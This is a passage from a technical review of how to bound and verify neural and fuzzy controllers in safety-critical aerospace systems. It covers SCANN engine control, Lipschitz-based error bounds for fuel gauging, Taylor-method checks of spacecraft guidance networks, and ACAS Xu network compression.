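Suppose now that each rule reaches only 2 units on either side of its centre. The rule at 0 stops at 2, and the rule at 5 doesn't start until 3. For an x between 2 and 3, all the weights are zero, so the formula divides zero by zero and the output is undefined. The same happens between 7 and 8.

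This gap in coverage is also a discontinuity, because the output is 2 on one side and 4 on the other. The software must still send the engine a command inside the gap. If it sends zero, the command drops from 2 to 0 and then jumps to 4 as x rises. If it holds the last valid command, the output stays at 2 until x passes 3 and then jumps to 4. As x falls again, the output stays at 4 until x drops below 2. The command at x = 2.5 then depends on whether x entered the gap from above or below, so f(x) alone no longer describes the controller.

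Rules can also be too narrow without leaving a gap. If each rule reaches a distance r, with r above 2.5 and no more than 5, neighbouring rules overlap over a width of 2r − 5. The output makes its whole change within that overlap, so the slope there is

(difference between the two outputs) / (2r − 5).

| Reach of each rule | Width of overlap | Steepest slope before learning | Steepest slope after learning |
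|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| 3 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| 2.6 | 0.2 | 10 | 15 |
| 2 | None | Output undefined in the gaps | Output undefined in the gaps |

The network with a reach of 2.6 has no gaps, and its output still stays between 1.5 and 4.5, but it is 25 times as steep as the original. A reviewer who checked only for gaps and output range would approve it. The limit on slope therefore depends on the width of the rules as well as their outputs. If learning can change the widths or move the centres, the safety argument must include limits on those too.

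Even the wide rules cover only a limited range of inputs. An x of 12 is outside the intended range, but the rule at 10 still applies and the output is 3. At 15, no rule applies. A faulty sensor that reads 40 would therefore leave the network in the same undefined state as an input that falls in a gap between rules, so the system needs a separate check on its inputs.

### The engine and its limits

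The application to engines builds on earlier work with hand-designed fuzzy rules. Chipperfield, Bica and Fleming (2002), in *Fuzzy Scheduling Control of a Gas Turbine Aero-Engine*, studied a simulated Rolls-Royce Spey, an engine with both civil and military uses. It has a low-pressure and a high-pressure compressor, each with its own turbine. Its control system sets three things:

- The fuel flow, which mainly determines the speed of the high-pressure shaft and the thrust.
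- The angle of the inlet guide vanes, which match the incoming air to the compressor.
- The area of the exhaust nozzle, which affects the pressures in the engine and therefore the thrust and the risk of surge.

The engine's sensors measure shaft speeds, temperatures and the speed of the air in the bypass duct, which carries air around the core. They do not measure the surge margin or the thrust, which the simulation calculates from the engine's internal state. The nozzle controller therefore protects the surge margin indirectly, using the duct air speed and the fan speed. A safety argument for the controller must show that these measurements track the surge margin closely enough and that the controller responds to them properly.

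Besides the 6.6% surge margin, Kurd and colleagues give objectives for normal operation of 833 °C for the jet pipe and 813 °C for the turbine blades, and a figure of 1,320 degrees a second for how fast the blade temperature changes. The rate matters because rapid heating and cooling fatigue the metal even when the temperature stays within its limit.

Chipperfield and colleagues use the same surge margin and jet-pipe temperature, but their figures for blade temperature don't agree with the 813 °C or with each other. Their list of design goals gives 1,540 °C. Their results section gives 879 °C as the goal, because the original controller reached that temperature, and 1,713 °C as the maximum permissible. A command that heated the blades to 900 °C would exceed the two lower figures but stay well below the two higher ones. Anyone deriving SCANN's bounds from this work would have to decide which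 figure marks the hazard.

Part of the difference comes from what the numbers are for. Chipperfield and colleagues took their goals from the performance of the original controller, and say that these goals aren't physical limits of the engine. They would accept a controller that reached 950 °C, since this is well below 1,713 °C. The York change from "correctly" to "safely" mapped depends on the same distinction between performance goals and physical limits.

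### What the fuzzy rules control

The conventional fuel controller compares the shaft speed that the pilot has demanded with the measured speed. It multiplies the error, e, by one number and the accumulated past error by another, then adds the results:

fuel command = K_P · e + K_I · (accumulated e).

An engine responds differently at idle and at full power, so the controller looks up suitable values of K_P and K_I, called gains, for the current shaft speed. Engineers work out the gains at several design points and interpolate linearly between them. The interpolated gains may not suit the engine's behavior between those points, which is one reason to try fuzzy rules.

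Chipperfield and colleagues used fuzzy rules to replace five such lookups: the two gains for fuel, the two for the nozzle, and the angle of the guide vanes. This took only 18 rules in total, two of them for the vanes. In the conventional controller, the vanes stay at one end of their travel below 78% shaft speed and at the other end above 91%, and move in proportion to speed in between.

For four of the five lookups, the fuzzy rules produce a gain, and the controller sends the engine the product of that gain and an error. If K_P changes by 0.1 while the speed error is 10 points, this part of the fuel command changes by 1 unit. If the error is zero, the same change in K_P has no effect. To bound how fast the fuel flow can change, the team therefore has to bound the error as well as the slope of the fuzzy function. The error can be large when a pilot pushes the lever forward quickly.

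It is also hard to choose one slope limit for the engine's whole speed range. Chipperfield and colleagues found that the transition from idle to normal running requires an abrupt change in the gains. A limit loose enough to allow this change would exclude very little elsewhere, while a tight limit would prevent the controller from making it. Separate limits for separate speed ranges would be more useful, but each would have to be derived.

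### Simulation results

Chipperfield and colleagues first designed the fuzzy rules by hand to imitate the conventional schedules. They simulated a sudden increase in demanded shaft speed from 65% to 100%. The goals included rise times of 4.63 seconds for shaft speed and 5.0 seconds for thrust, a final thrust of 56.38 kN, and a surge margin of 6.6%. The fuzzy controller behaved almost exactly like the original, with slightly better blade temperature and surge margin.

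They then used a genetic algorithm, which repeatedly varies and selects candidate designs, to look for better settings. The search kept the rules fixed but could change the ranges over which they applied and the scaling of their inputs and outputs. Some restriction was necessary because radical changes to the shape of the schedules could make the engine unstable. This supports the idea of bounded learning, but the search could still change the widths of the rules, which affects how steep the function is.

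No candidate controller met all nine design goals for a large change in speed. Thrust was involved in 67% of the conflicts between goals, and it conflicted most strongly with surge margin, blade temperature and the pressure ratio across the fan. The search could find controllers that made different trade-offs, such as more thrust with hotter blades, and an engineer would then choose among them.

After further tuning at individual speeds, the chosen controller improved the thrust response across the range from 65% to 100%. At the transition from idle, it gave significantly more thrust with a slightly smaller surge margin, and the response was smooth. In the hardest test, the demand went from 85% to 55% and then to 100% in quick succession. The fuzzy controller again gave more thrust than the original, overshot less and settled faster, without violating the engine's physical constraints.

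These performance results are good, but they cover only the simulated manoeuvres. Kurd and colleagues comment that the method gives little or no assurance against hazardous behaviour such as a discontinuous output. The results also come from a controller without SCANN's constraints, so they can't show that those constraints work.

Kurd and Kelly (2005), in *Using Safety Critical Artificial Neural Networks in Gas Turbine Aero-Engine Control*, applied SCANN to a gas turbine model. They followed the development process from hazard analysis to safety argument and reported simulation results on both benefits and safety. According to them, SCANN can adapt to engine degradation and is more cost-efficient than conventional approaches. Simulation can show that the constraints hold in particular runs, but the stronger claim that learning can never produce a hazardous function still depends on the constraints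 being right.

### Rate limiters

The Spey's rate limiter acts on the pilot's demand before the fuel controller compares it with the measured speed. If the pilot pushes the lever forward suddenly, the controller receives a gradually increasing demand. This keeps the speed error smaller, and therefore the fuel command too.

A limiter in this position doesn't protect against a jump in the measured speed. If the speed sensor fails and its reading drops by 20 points, the error immediately grows by 20 points, and the fuel command may jump with it. A limiter on the fuel command would prevent that jump by moving the command towards the controller's requested value by at most R · Δt in each cycle, where R is the largest permitted rate of change and Δt is the cycle length.

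In the example with narrow rules, the output jumps from 2 to 4 if the software holds the last valid command. With R set to 1 unit a second, the jump becomes a two-second ramp. The fuel valve no longer has to move suddenly, but for those two seconds the engine receives commands that no rule produced, and the gap between the rules remains. A limiter also delays a steadily wrong command without correcting it.

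The limiter's drawback is that it delays changes in the demanded speed. If it lets the demanded speed rise by 10 percentage points a second, a change from 65% to 100% takes 3.5 seconds, most of the 5.0 seconds that Chipperfield and colleagues allow for the thrust to rise. At 5 points a second, the change would take 7 seconds. That might be fine in cruise but dangerous for a pilot who has to abandon a landing.

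The limit could be different in the two directions, so that the controller can cut fuel quickly if the engine is about to overspeed. But cutting fuel too quickly can put out the flame. Delay in a feedback loop can also make it oscillate, because the controller keeps correcting an error that its earlier command was about to remove. The team therefore has to examine the controller, the limiter and the engine together.

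*Incorporating Risk into Control Design for Emergency Operation of Turbo-Fan Engines* (Weiss, Kolmanovsky and Merrill, 2011) proposes relaxing the constraints that limit thrust response when an aircraft needs to manoeuvre urgently during take-off or landing. The amount of relaxation depends on the monitored condition of the individual engine. An engine in good condition can probably tolerate faster acceleration than one with worn blades, but a fixed limiter has to be slow enough for the worn engine, so it also slows engines in better condition.

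### Where fixed bounds fail

By 2009, Kurd and colleagues had found the same problem in SCANN. Learning could change the rules, but their bounds stayed as the analysts had set them before release. Those bounds assume a particular operating context. If the turbine blades suddenly wear out or overheat, a previously safe command may become unsafe, and the safety argument will no longer apply even if the network stays within every bound.

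The bounds can also be too strict. A controller that keeps to the normal surge margin may not provide the thrust needed to avoid a collision. Kurd and colleagues therefore raise the blade temperature to 1,730 °C and lower the surge margin in their emergency objectives. These objectives would be poor for an ordinary flight, so the designers can't use them all the time.

Such bounds are also impractical to set for controllers with several inputs, mainly because an analyst would have to decide how far each rule's output could safely move in its own combination of conditions. If each input has five ranges, from very low to very high, a complete rule set has five rules for one input, 125 for three and 15,625 for six. Calculating the consequences of the bounds is less of a problem, because a weighted average stays within the range of the rule outputs however many inputs there are.

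The controllers also interact. A change in nozzle area affects the surge margin, so the safe fuel command depends on what the nozzle controller is doing. Bounds derived for the fuel controller alone may no longer hold once the nozzle controller has learnt something new. Kurd and colleagues conclude that the team can't consider each adaptive controller independently of the others.

Changing the bounds in flight would help with the problem of context but would bring back the risk of an output spike. In the three-rule example, suppose that the rule at 5 has learnt an output of 4.4 and that x is exactly 5. If new bounds then cap this rule's output at 3.5, the command has to drop by at least 0.9 at once.

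Despite these criticisms, Kurd, Kelly and colleagues (2009) still held in *Towards establishing a self-management architecture for dynamic risk management* that adaptive controllers had met performance and safety objectives in complex problems such as engine control. In response, they proposed adding a system that would revise the objectives and bounds during flight.

### Managing risk in flight

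Kurd and colleagues call this dynamic risk management. The system would monitor the engine and its surroundings, predict which risks are growing, and work out new controller settings. It would do this continuously because a plan could be out of date by the time it was finished. For example, the turbine blades may exceed their temperature limit while the system is working out how to slow an overspeeding shaft.

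The system starts by deciding what matters most. In ordinary flight, maximising fuel flow is a performance goal. During collision avoidance, it becomes a safety goal, and protecting the blades drops down the list. The system writes the current priorities into a safety policy, which also assigns tasks to the controllers. In one example, the policy asks for maximum thrust, lets the surge margin fall to just above 0.5%, and gives the task to the fuel and guide-vane controllers. (The group's own table of emergency objectives has 1%, so the acceptable margin is evidently not settled.)

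A genetic algorithm then searches for fuzzy rules to carry out the policy. The search covers all the controllers together to avoid conflicts between them. To save time, it starts from a stored catalogue of conditions and the rules that suited them. Analysts would prepare some of these entries before release. Kurd and colleagues prefer this to a system that only picks from ready-made controllers, since a real emergency may not match any situation the designers anticipated.

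Before the engine uses a new set of rules, a component called the safety discriminator tests the rules on a detailed model of the engine and rejects them if they aren't predicted to reduce the risk acceptably. Each accepted set has a limited lifetime. If the model predicts that the blades will fail after a certain time under heavy use, the system has to act and replan within that time.

Smoothing functions handle the switch from the old rules to the new ones. A simple version would blend the two outputs:

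command = (1 − s) · f_old(x) + s · f_new(x),

with s rising steadily from 0 to 1 over T seconds. If x stays the same, the command changes at a rate of |f_new(x) − f_old(x)| / T. For the drop of 0.9 in the three-rule example, a limit of 0.3 units a second requires T to be at least three seconds. If the new solution is valid for only two seconds, no transition can be both slow enough for the hardware and quick enough to be useful. Kurd and colleagues recognise the conflict and require the transition to finish within the lifetime of the policy.

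They outline the safety argument for all this in GSN, with five claims under the top goal:

- The system can determine the current and future levels of risk.
- It can find a solution that reduces the risk without adding new and unnecessary ones.
- It can do so in the time available.
- The controllers comply with the solution.
- The system is valid for the context in which it operates.

The argument covers "unexpected" conditions, such as overheated blades in a well-maintained engine, because analysts can anticipate them and list them as hazards. It does not cover "unknown" conditions, which nobody has thought of. Dynamic risk management therefore extends coverage to more operating conditions but still relies on people to list the hazards before release.

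It also relies heavily on the engine model. Kurd and colleagues note that even tiny changes in the real engine can significantly affect the model's accuracy, so the system would have to keep adjusting the model in flight. If a faulty sensor supplies the data for these adjustments, a dangerous set of rules may pass the check against the model. The new argument therefore depends on the model, the sensors and the search all being reliable during an emergency, whereas SCANN's original argument depended on a reliable hazard analysis, which engineers could review without time pressure.

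Time is also a serious difficulty. Chipperfield and colleagues used their genetic algorithm at the design stage, when there was no emergency to respond to. If simulating one manoeuvre takes a tenth of a second and the search tries 50 candidates in each of 40 rounds, the 2,000 simulations take 200 seconds. A collision could be over long before then. The stored catalogue would shorten the search, but only if it contains something close to the current situation.

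This proposal is in some tension with Kurd and colleagues' earlier view that relying solely on empirical performance results is inappropriate for certification. The discriminator would check for excessive outputs and derivatives by running each candidate on the engine model, which is a form of testing. Much of this testing is unnecessary for a fuzzy network because, as the three-rule example shows, the output's range and steepest slope over all inputs can follow directly from the rules. A quick calculation could reject unsuitable sets of rules before any simulation, leaving the model to predict how the engine would respond to the rest.

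The proposal was far from a finished safety case. In a simulated example from Kurd and colleagues, the discriminator accepted some solutions and rejected others, but the automatic generation of safety policies and the accuracy of the models remained open problems. *A Risk Management Architecture for Emergency Integrated Aircraft Control* (McGlynn, Litt and colleagues, 2011) also concluded that running an engine beyond its normal limits could make aircraft safer in emergencies, and that doing this well would require sophisticated risk estimation and a system to manage the risk. A conventional controller with fixed limits is much easier to certify, but it can't offer the extra thrust.

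## Fuel gauging and spacecraft guidance: from tested points to all inputs

A fuzzy network's range and steepest slope follow from its rules. An ordinary network has no such rules, but its weights still limit how steep its function can be. Engineers can use that limit to extend test results to the inputs between test points. Zakrzewski, at the aerospace company Goodrich, did this in *Verification of a trained neural network accuracy* (2001). He measured the error on a uniform grid of test points, then used the steepest possible slopes of the network and its target function to bound the error everywhere in between.

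Goodrich applied the method to aircraft fuel gauging. The network estimates how much fuel is in a tank but issues no commands, so it is not a controller. A wrong reading does harm only through the crew or software that relies on it. Hull, Ward and Zakrzewski (2002), in *Verification and validation of neural networks for safety-critical applications*, moved closer to control by applying the method to polynomial networks that replace lookup tables in flight control systems. Their analysis formed the basis of a software tool that the US Federal Aviation Administration was then qualifying.

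### A network in place of a table

In *Method of verifying pretrained neural net mapping for use in safety-critical software*, a patent filed in 1999, Zakrzewski says neural networks have a reputation for unpredictability because people confuse training with operation. He argues that a network with fixed weights should be no harder to certify than a lookup table, which the aviation industry already accepts.

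A lookup table stores the output at a grid of inputs and interpolates between them. With ten values for each of six inputs, it has a million entries. A network with the same six inputs and one layer of 20 hidden units would need only 161 numbers.

The table does have one advantage for a safety case, which is that an engineer can find its full output range by inspecting its entries. This works because an interpolated value always lies between the smallest and largest of the stored values around it. Nobody can read a tight range off the network's 161 weights in the same way. Zakrzewski's method is meant to bound both the network's output and its error.

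### The bound between test points

Let f be the network and g the target function. Suppose that:

- at every test point, f and g differ by at most e;
- every input in the domain lies within a distance h of some test point;
- f has Lipschitz constant L_f and g has Lipschitz constant L_g.

Take any input x and a test point s within h of it. The difference between f(x) and g(x) can't exceed the sum of three differences, from f(x) to f(s), from f(s) to g(s), and from g(s) to g(x):

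|f(x) − g(x)| ≤ |f(x) − f(s)| + |f(s) − g(s)| + |g(s) − g(x)|.

The Lipschitz constants limit the outer two terms to L_f · h and L_g · h, and the tests limit the middle one to e. At every input in the domain, then,

|f(x) − g(x)| ≤ e + (L_f + L_g) · h.

The bound requires e from the mapping argument, h from the coverage argument, and the two Lipschitz constants from the continuity argument.

Suppose the largest error in the tests is 0.01, the two Lipschitz constants add up to 2, and the safety case allows errors of up to 0.05. Then 2h can be at most 0.04, so h can be at most 0.02. If distance means the largest difference in any single input, a test point at the centre of a cell covers 0.02 in each direction. The cell can therefore be 0.04 wide, and an input that runs from 0 to 1 needs 25 cells.

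| Number of inputs | Test points |
|---|---|
| 1 | 25 |
| 2 | 625 |
| 4 | 390,625 |
| 8 | About 150 billion |

The choice of distance measure affects how many points the grid needs. If the Lipschitz constants refer to straight-line distance, the corners of a cell are further from its centre than its faces are, so the cells have to be smaller. The four-input grid then needs 50 cells per axis, or 6.25 million points, and the eight-input grid needs over 600 trillion points.

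A network that fails this check may still be accurate everywhere. If the bound is 0.07, the team has only failed to show that the error is below 0.05. It can then test more closely spaced points or look for smaller Lipschitz constants.

Zakrzewski also uses a sharper version of the bound, which takes account of slopes. If the network imitates its target well, their slopes should be similar too, and the error should change slowly from point to point. Let G be the largest slope of the error at the test points, and let K be a Lipschitz constant for that slope. The error between test points is then at most

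e + G · h + ½ K · h².

With G = 0.1 and K = 10, the same tolerance of 0.05 allows h to be 0.08 instead of 0.02. Seven cells per axis are then enough, and the eight-input grid shrinks from about 150 billion points to 5.8 million, but the team has to bound both the slopes and how fast they change. A lookup table's slope changes abruptly at the edges of its cells, so Zakrzewski aligns the test grid with the table and treats each cell separately.

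### Targets that jump

All of this fails if the target jumps, because it then has no finite Lipschitz constant. Suppose the target is 0 up to an input of 0.51 and 1 above it, and the test points nearest the jump are at 0.50 and 0.54. A network that climbs steadily from 0 to 1 between those two points can match the target exactly at every test point. Just above 0.51, though, its output is about 0.25 and the target is 1, so the error is about 0.75.

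A finer grid doesn't help. If the target jumps from 0 to 1, a continuous network gives almost the same output for two inputs that are close enough together on opposite sides of the jump, so it must be wrong by about 0.5 or more for at least one of them. The team can divide the domain at the jump and apply the bound to each part, but it has to decide separately what output is acceptable near the boundary. The collision-avoidance tables in the next case have this problem.

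### Noisy sensors and a model of the tank

A network that replaces a table has the same inputs as the table, but a fuel-gauging network may have to work from redundant, noisy sensors of pressure, temperature, acceleration and the travel time of ultrasonic pulses. For this case, Zakrzewski places the grid over the physical state of the tank rather than the sensor readings. In his example, the state consists of two attitude angles, the height of the fuel surface, the fuel temperature and the size of the acceleration. A computer model calculates the expected sensor readings for each state, and the network converts those readings into a fuel quantity.

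This keeps the grid small no matter how many sensors there are. Zakrzewski (2004), in *Method and apparatus for randomized verification of neural nets*, calculates that dividing each axis into 20 intervals gives 4.08 million test points in five dimensions and 2.78 × 10²⁶ in 20 dimensions. At 20 million evaluations a second, the larger grid would take more than four hundred billion years.

However, the grid contains only readings the model can produce, so Zakrzewski adds an allowance for noise, equal to the network's Lipschitz constant multiplied by the largest possible noise. If that constant is 1 and the noise can reach 0.01, the error bound grows by 0.01. In the earlier example, h would have to fall from 0.02 to 0.015 to compensate, and the four-input grid would grow from 390,625 points to about 1.3 million.

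A failed sensor's error can far exceed the noise allowance, and then the guarantee no longer applies. For the simpler table replacement, Zakrzewski has the software move any out-of-range input to a nearby value inside the range. The output then stays within its proven range but may be wrong. If the true input is 5 and a broken sensor reads 40, moving the reading back to a limit of 10 produces a believable output for the wrong state, so the safety case still needs a way to detect the fault.

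The target also comes from the model, so if the model has the wrong shape for the tank, a network can pass every check and still give the wrong fuel quantity. Zakrzewski suggests widening the noise bounds to cover errors in the model, and accepts that the model and the sensors may need certification.

### Random tests instead of a grid

Zakrzewski reports that a typical fuel-gauging grid has one to ten million points, which is manageable. A ten-dimensional grid would have 1.67 × 10¹³ points and take nearly ten days at the same speed, and a network that also uses past readings can easily have more than ten inputs. For such cases, *Randomized approach to verification of neural networks* (Zakrzewski, 2004) proposes random tests, because the number required doesn't depend on the number of inputs.

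Zakrzewski's calculation uses (1 − p)ⁿ, the probability that a network with failure rate p passes n tests without a failure. To have at most a one-in-a-billion chance of passing a network that fails more than once in a billion inputs, a team needs about 20.7 billion tests. At 20 million tests a second, that takes 17 minutes, although computing the correct answer for each test may be much slower. A general statistical formula that allows for some failures would require around 10¹⁹ tests. Zakrzewski needs far fewer because he rejects the network after a single failure.

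But the result is a probability for one random input, not a failure rate per flight hour. A gauge that updates ten times a second makes 36,000 estimates an hour. If each had an independent one-in-a-billion chance of being wrong, the hourly rate would be 3.6 × 10⁻⁵. In practice the estimates are far from independent, because an aircraft can cruise for hours in nearly the same state. If that state lies in the small region where the network fails, the gauge is wrong for the whole cruise, and only a bound that holds between the test points can rule this out.

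### Computing a network's Lipschitz constant

A loose Lipschitz constant increases the number of test points the grid method needs. If the bound on the total slope is ten times too large, the points have to be ten times closer together, and a four-input grid needs 10,000 times as many.

The simplest bound on a network's Lipschitz constant is the product of its layers' norms, where a layer's norm is the largest factor by which its weights can stretch the distance between two inputs. This bound is valid because common units such as ReLU never increase a difference. It is often far too large because it combines the maximum stretch from every layer, and these maximums may not occur together.

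A tiny ReLU network shows the problem:

f(x) = max(0, x) − max(0, −x).

This always equals x, so its true Lipschitz constant is 1. The first layer's weights turn x into the pair (x, −x), which stretches distances by √2. The second layer subtracts the two results and can stretch distances by another √2, so the product of the layers' constants is 2. Ten copies in a row still return x, but the product is 1,024. If the target's constant is also 1, using this product instead of the true constant would increase the two-input grid in the earlier example from 625 points to about 164 million.

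Local bounds avoid much of this loss. For positive x, the second unit is always off, and without it the product for the remaining unit is exactly 1. Zakrzewski had already proposed a separate bound for each cell of the grid, because most units don't reach their steepest slope inside a small cell.

Finding the steepest slope of a whole network exactly is hard. A ReLU network with 100 units has up to 2¹⁰⁰ combinations of on and off units, each with its own slope, and the analyst has to find the steepest one that can occur. The problem is NP-hard, so no known algorithm solves every case efficiently. The review *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (2026) describes LipMIP, a method that is exact for ReLU networks on a bounded domain but needs much more computation than approximate methods.

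Methods based on semidefinite programming, a form of optimisation over matrices, fall between these extremes. The best known, LipSDP, uses the fact that a unit's output changes by between 0 and 1 times the change in its input. It searches for a single inequality across all the layers that proves a bound for every pair of inputs. This usually gives a smaller constant than multiplying the norms, but the optimisation becomes very slow for deep networks.

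*ECLipsE-Gen-Local* (Xu and Sivaranjani, 2025) splits the large optimisation into one small problem per layer, so the computation grows in proportion to depth. It also narrows each unit's range of slopes to those possible in the chosen input region. Xu and Sivaranjani report speed-ups of several orders of magnitude over earlier semidefinite methods. For very small regions, their bound comes close to the network's actual slope at the centre. The method can also bound a single output's response to a single input, which is useful for a controller whose inputs have different units.

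Some faster tools, such as CLEVER, only estimate the constant. CLEVER measures slopes at sampled points and extrapolates from them to estimate the largest slope. A sharp spike between the samples could be missing from both the measured errors and the estimated slope, so such an estimate can't support the bound. Zhou, Shaikh and colleagues (2022) cite evidence that CLEVER is inaccurate on parts of the input domain even for small networks.

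A safety case that relies on a computed constant needs evidence for the tool that produced it, even if the tool uses a proven method. Zhou and colleagues point out that LipMIP has a sound theory but runs in ordinary floating-point arithmetic, whose rounding errors can make the answer inaccurate. The theory of LipSDP also had problems. *A Scalable Approach for Safe and Robust Learning via Lipschitz-Constrained Networks* (2025) restricts one of its matrices to a diagonal form because researchers had found counterexamples to a more general version.

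Designers can avoid some of this work by limiting the Lipschitz constant during training. If every layer preserves distances, for example, the product of the norms is 1 at any depth. *Efficient Robust Conformal Prediction via Lipschitz-Bounded Networks* (2025) uses networks constrained this way for classification, partly because their Lipschitz constants are easier to estimate tightly. For a controller, the limit also has to be high enough to allow any fast response the plant needs.

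### Taylor polynomials for guidance networks

*Sample-Free Safety Assessment of Neural Network Controllers via Taylor Methods* (Evans and Armellin, 2026) examines spacecraft guidance networks, which do issue commands. The networks take a spacecraft's position and velocity and return a thrust direction. Each command affects the next input, so bounding each one separately wouldn't show where the spacecraft ends up. Evans and Armellin therefore put the network into the equations of motion and bound the result of the whole flight. Adaptive cruise control raises the same closed-loop problem.

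They use differential algebra, which replaces the numbers in a calculation with polynomials. Let an input be 2 + δ, where δ is an unknown small deviation, and keep terms up to δ². Its cube is then

(2 + δ)³ ≈ 8 + 12δ + 6δ².

The polynomial omits the δ³ term, so for δ = 0.1 it gives 9.26 instead of the true value, 9.261. It is a Taylor polynomial, which approximates a function near one point from its derivatives there. The software computes it by ordinary addition and multiplication.

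For a flight, the software starts from the planned position plus an unknown deviation in each coordinate. It then runs the usual step-by-step simulation, including the network's calculations, with polynomials in place of numbers. The final position and velocity are polynomials in the starting deviations, so a single run describes all the flights that start near the planned position.

The polynomials can get long. *Rapid nonlinear convex guidance using a monomial method* (2024) gives the number of coefficients in a polynomial of order j in N variables as (N + j)! / (N! j!). That is 70 for four variables at order 4, 330 for seven variables at order 4, and 6,435 for seven variables at order 8.

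Some flights arrive sooner than others, so Evans and Armellin study the state at an event, such as the closest approach to the target, rather than at a fixed finishing time. The simulation usually steps slightly past the event, so they also expand the state in terms of time and solve the polynomial for the exact moment. This gives the state at the event as a function of the starting deviations.

They then bound the polynomial without sampling it. After scaling, every deviation lies between −1 and 1, so no term can be larger in size than its coefficient. Consider an invented result,

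P(δ) = 3 + 0.5δ − 0.4δ².

This rule puts P between 2.1 and 3.9. The true maximum of P is about 3.16, and the upper bound is higher because the rule lets the two terms reach their extremes separately. If the safety limit were 3.5, a safe set of starting positions would fail the check. Splitting the set in half and expanding again around the centre of each half gives upper bounds of 3.2 and 3.3, so both halves pass.

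### What the remainder requires

The bound on the polynomial isn't yet a bound on the flight, because the polynomial leaves out the higher-order terms. For a function of one variable and deviations up to r, Taylor's theorem limits the error of an order-n polynomial to

C · rⁿ⁺¹,

where C is the largest size of the (n + 1)th derivative anywhere in the region, divided by (n + 1)!. At order 4, halving the region reduces this limit by a factor of 32. The software splits a region automatically when it estimates that the error is above a set tolerance, and it chooses the variable that contributes most.

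The theorem requires derivatives up to order n + 1 to exist. A ReLU network has no derivative at its kinks, so Evans and Armellin train networks whose hidden units compute sines. A controller that switches abruptly between modes would cause the same problem.

A proof also needs a value for C, which means bounding the fifth derivative of the whole flight across the region. Evans and Armellin extrapolate instead of computing this bound. They add up the sizes of the coefficients at each order, fit an exponential curve to the totals, and read off the next value. If the totals for orders 1 to 4 were 0.8, 0.2, 0.05 and 0.0125, the curve would give 0.003125 for order 5.

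They treat this value as an upper bound, but I think it is only an estimate. Adding 0.5δ⁵ to the function would leave the first four totals unchanged and make the true remainder much larger than the fit predicts. Even if the pattern continued perfectly, the terms from order 5 onwards would add up to 0.0042, a third more than the estimate. The published bound also has no separate allowance for rounding or for errors in the step-by-step simulation. Their safety results therefore depend on these estimates being correct.

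### A rendezvous and a flight to Mars

The first test is a rendezvous between two spacecraft in neighbouring orbits, simplified to two dimensions. The network has five hidden layers of 32 units and learned from ten million samples of time-optimal flights. Evans and Armellin let the starting position vary by up to 55 metres in one direction and 150 metres in the other.

They score each flight at its closest approach, and a score of 1 or less is acceptable. A miss of 5 metres with a velocity error of 0.01 metres a second scores exactly 1. Because the score combines the two errors, a flight with no velocity error could pass with a miss of about 7 metres. If 5 metres were a hard limit, for instance because of the size of a docking port, the team would need a separate check on position.

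The software divided the starting area into 35 regions. Five failed, all near one edge, with a worst score of 2.33. The remaining regions made up 92.2% of the area. Some flights in the failed regions may be acceptable, since the polynomial bounds can be too wide, and a finer division could show which.

The second network guides a spacecraft from Earth to Mars on a flight lasting about 1,114 days. It has five hidden layers of 64 units. The starting position can vary by up to 125,000 kilometres along two axes and 25,000 along the third. The event is the spacecraft's entry into the region where Mars's gravity dominates, and the measure is its speed relative to Mars at that point.

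To set the limit, Evans and Armellin simulated 10,000 optimal flights, took the highest arrival speed, 296.25 metres a second, and added 10%. This limit of about 326 metres a second is a performance goal like those for the Spey engine. Evans and Armellin don't show that a spacecraft arriving at 330 metres a second would be in danger.

This time the software needed 478 regions, and a large part of the starting volume failed. Any deviation from the planned start in two particular directions, however small, put the spacecraft in a failed region. Evans and Armellin concluded that the controller could be considered inadequate for safe operation and might need retraining and reassessment.

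A tiny change in the starting position shouldn't make the arrival speed jump, because the network and the equations of motion are smooth. The label jumps because it applies to a whole region and reflects the worst bound anywhere inside it, so the result for very small deviations is less alarming than it sounds. Smaller regions near the planned start would show how far the spacecraft can deviate before it exceeds the limit.

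Both tests vary only the starting position. They fix the starting velocity and leave out sensor noise and underperforming thrusters, so even a flawless map of safe starting positions would cover only spacecraft that start at the planned velocity and then measure and thrust perfectly. Velocity errors, sensor noise and thruster errors could be added as variables, but this would make the polynomials longer and probably create many more regions.

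## Aircraft collision avoidance: a network that replaces a table

The spacecraft networks learned from sample flights, so nobody had a complete list of right answers to check them against. Aircraft collision avoidance has such a list in the form of a large table of scores, and designers want to replace the table with a network mainly because a network takes up less memory.

ACAS X (Airborne Collision Avoidance System X) is a family of systems that advise a manoeuvre when another aircraft, called the intruder, comes too close. ACAS Xa tells the pilots of crewed aircraft to climb or descend. ACAS Xu is for unmanned aircraft and can also tell the remote pilot to turn. The designers model an encounter as a Markov decision process, in which each advisory leads to various next states with known probabilities. The model penalises near-collisions, needless alerts and reversals of direction. An algorithm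 uses this model to score every advisory in every state, and the system issues the advisory with the best score.

*Deep Neural Network Compression for Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (Julian, Kochenderfer and Owen, 2018) describes the ACAS Xu table for turns. The table has seven inputs: the distance to the intruder, the direction to it, its relative heading, the speeds of the two aircraft, the time until they lose vertical separation, and the previous advisory. The five possible advisories are clear of conflict, a weak turn to the left or right at 1.5 degrees a second, and a strong turn to either side at 3 degrees a second. The table has 120 million grid points with five scores at each, and it takes up more than 2 GB even after its designers cut it to 1/180 of its original size. Older aircraft computers could hold about 120 MB.

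Julian and his co-authors trained one 2.4 MB network to reproduce the table's scores. It chose the same advisory as the table at 98% of the grid points but took 50 times as long to run. They therefore replaced it with 45 small networks, one for each combination of nine time values and five previous advisories, and this set ran slightly faster than the table.

Some ACAS X systems are not publicly available, so Julian and Kochenderfer published two similar but simpler systems for research in *Guaranteeing Safety for Neural Network-Based Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (2019). HorizontalCAS (HCAS) advises turns, and VerticalCAS (VCAS) advises climbs and descents.

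| | ACAS Xu | HCAS | VCAS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advisories | 5 | 5 | 9 |
| Networks | 45 | 40 | 9 |
| Inputs to each network | 5 | 3 | 3 |
| Hidden layers | 6 layers of 45 units | 5 layers of 25 units | 5 layers of 25 units |
| Size of the score table | Over 2 GB | 40.6 MB | 1.22 GB |
| Size of the networks | Under 3 MB | 442 KB | 103 KB |
| Same advisory as the table | 98% (single large network) | 97.9% | 94.9% |

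The VCAS table is nearly 12,000 times as large as the networks, partly because the networks do a simpler task. The table covers 39 vertical speeds for the intruder, while the networks assume that the intruder flies level. A table for level intruders alone would need about 31 MB, about 300 times as much as the networks.

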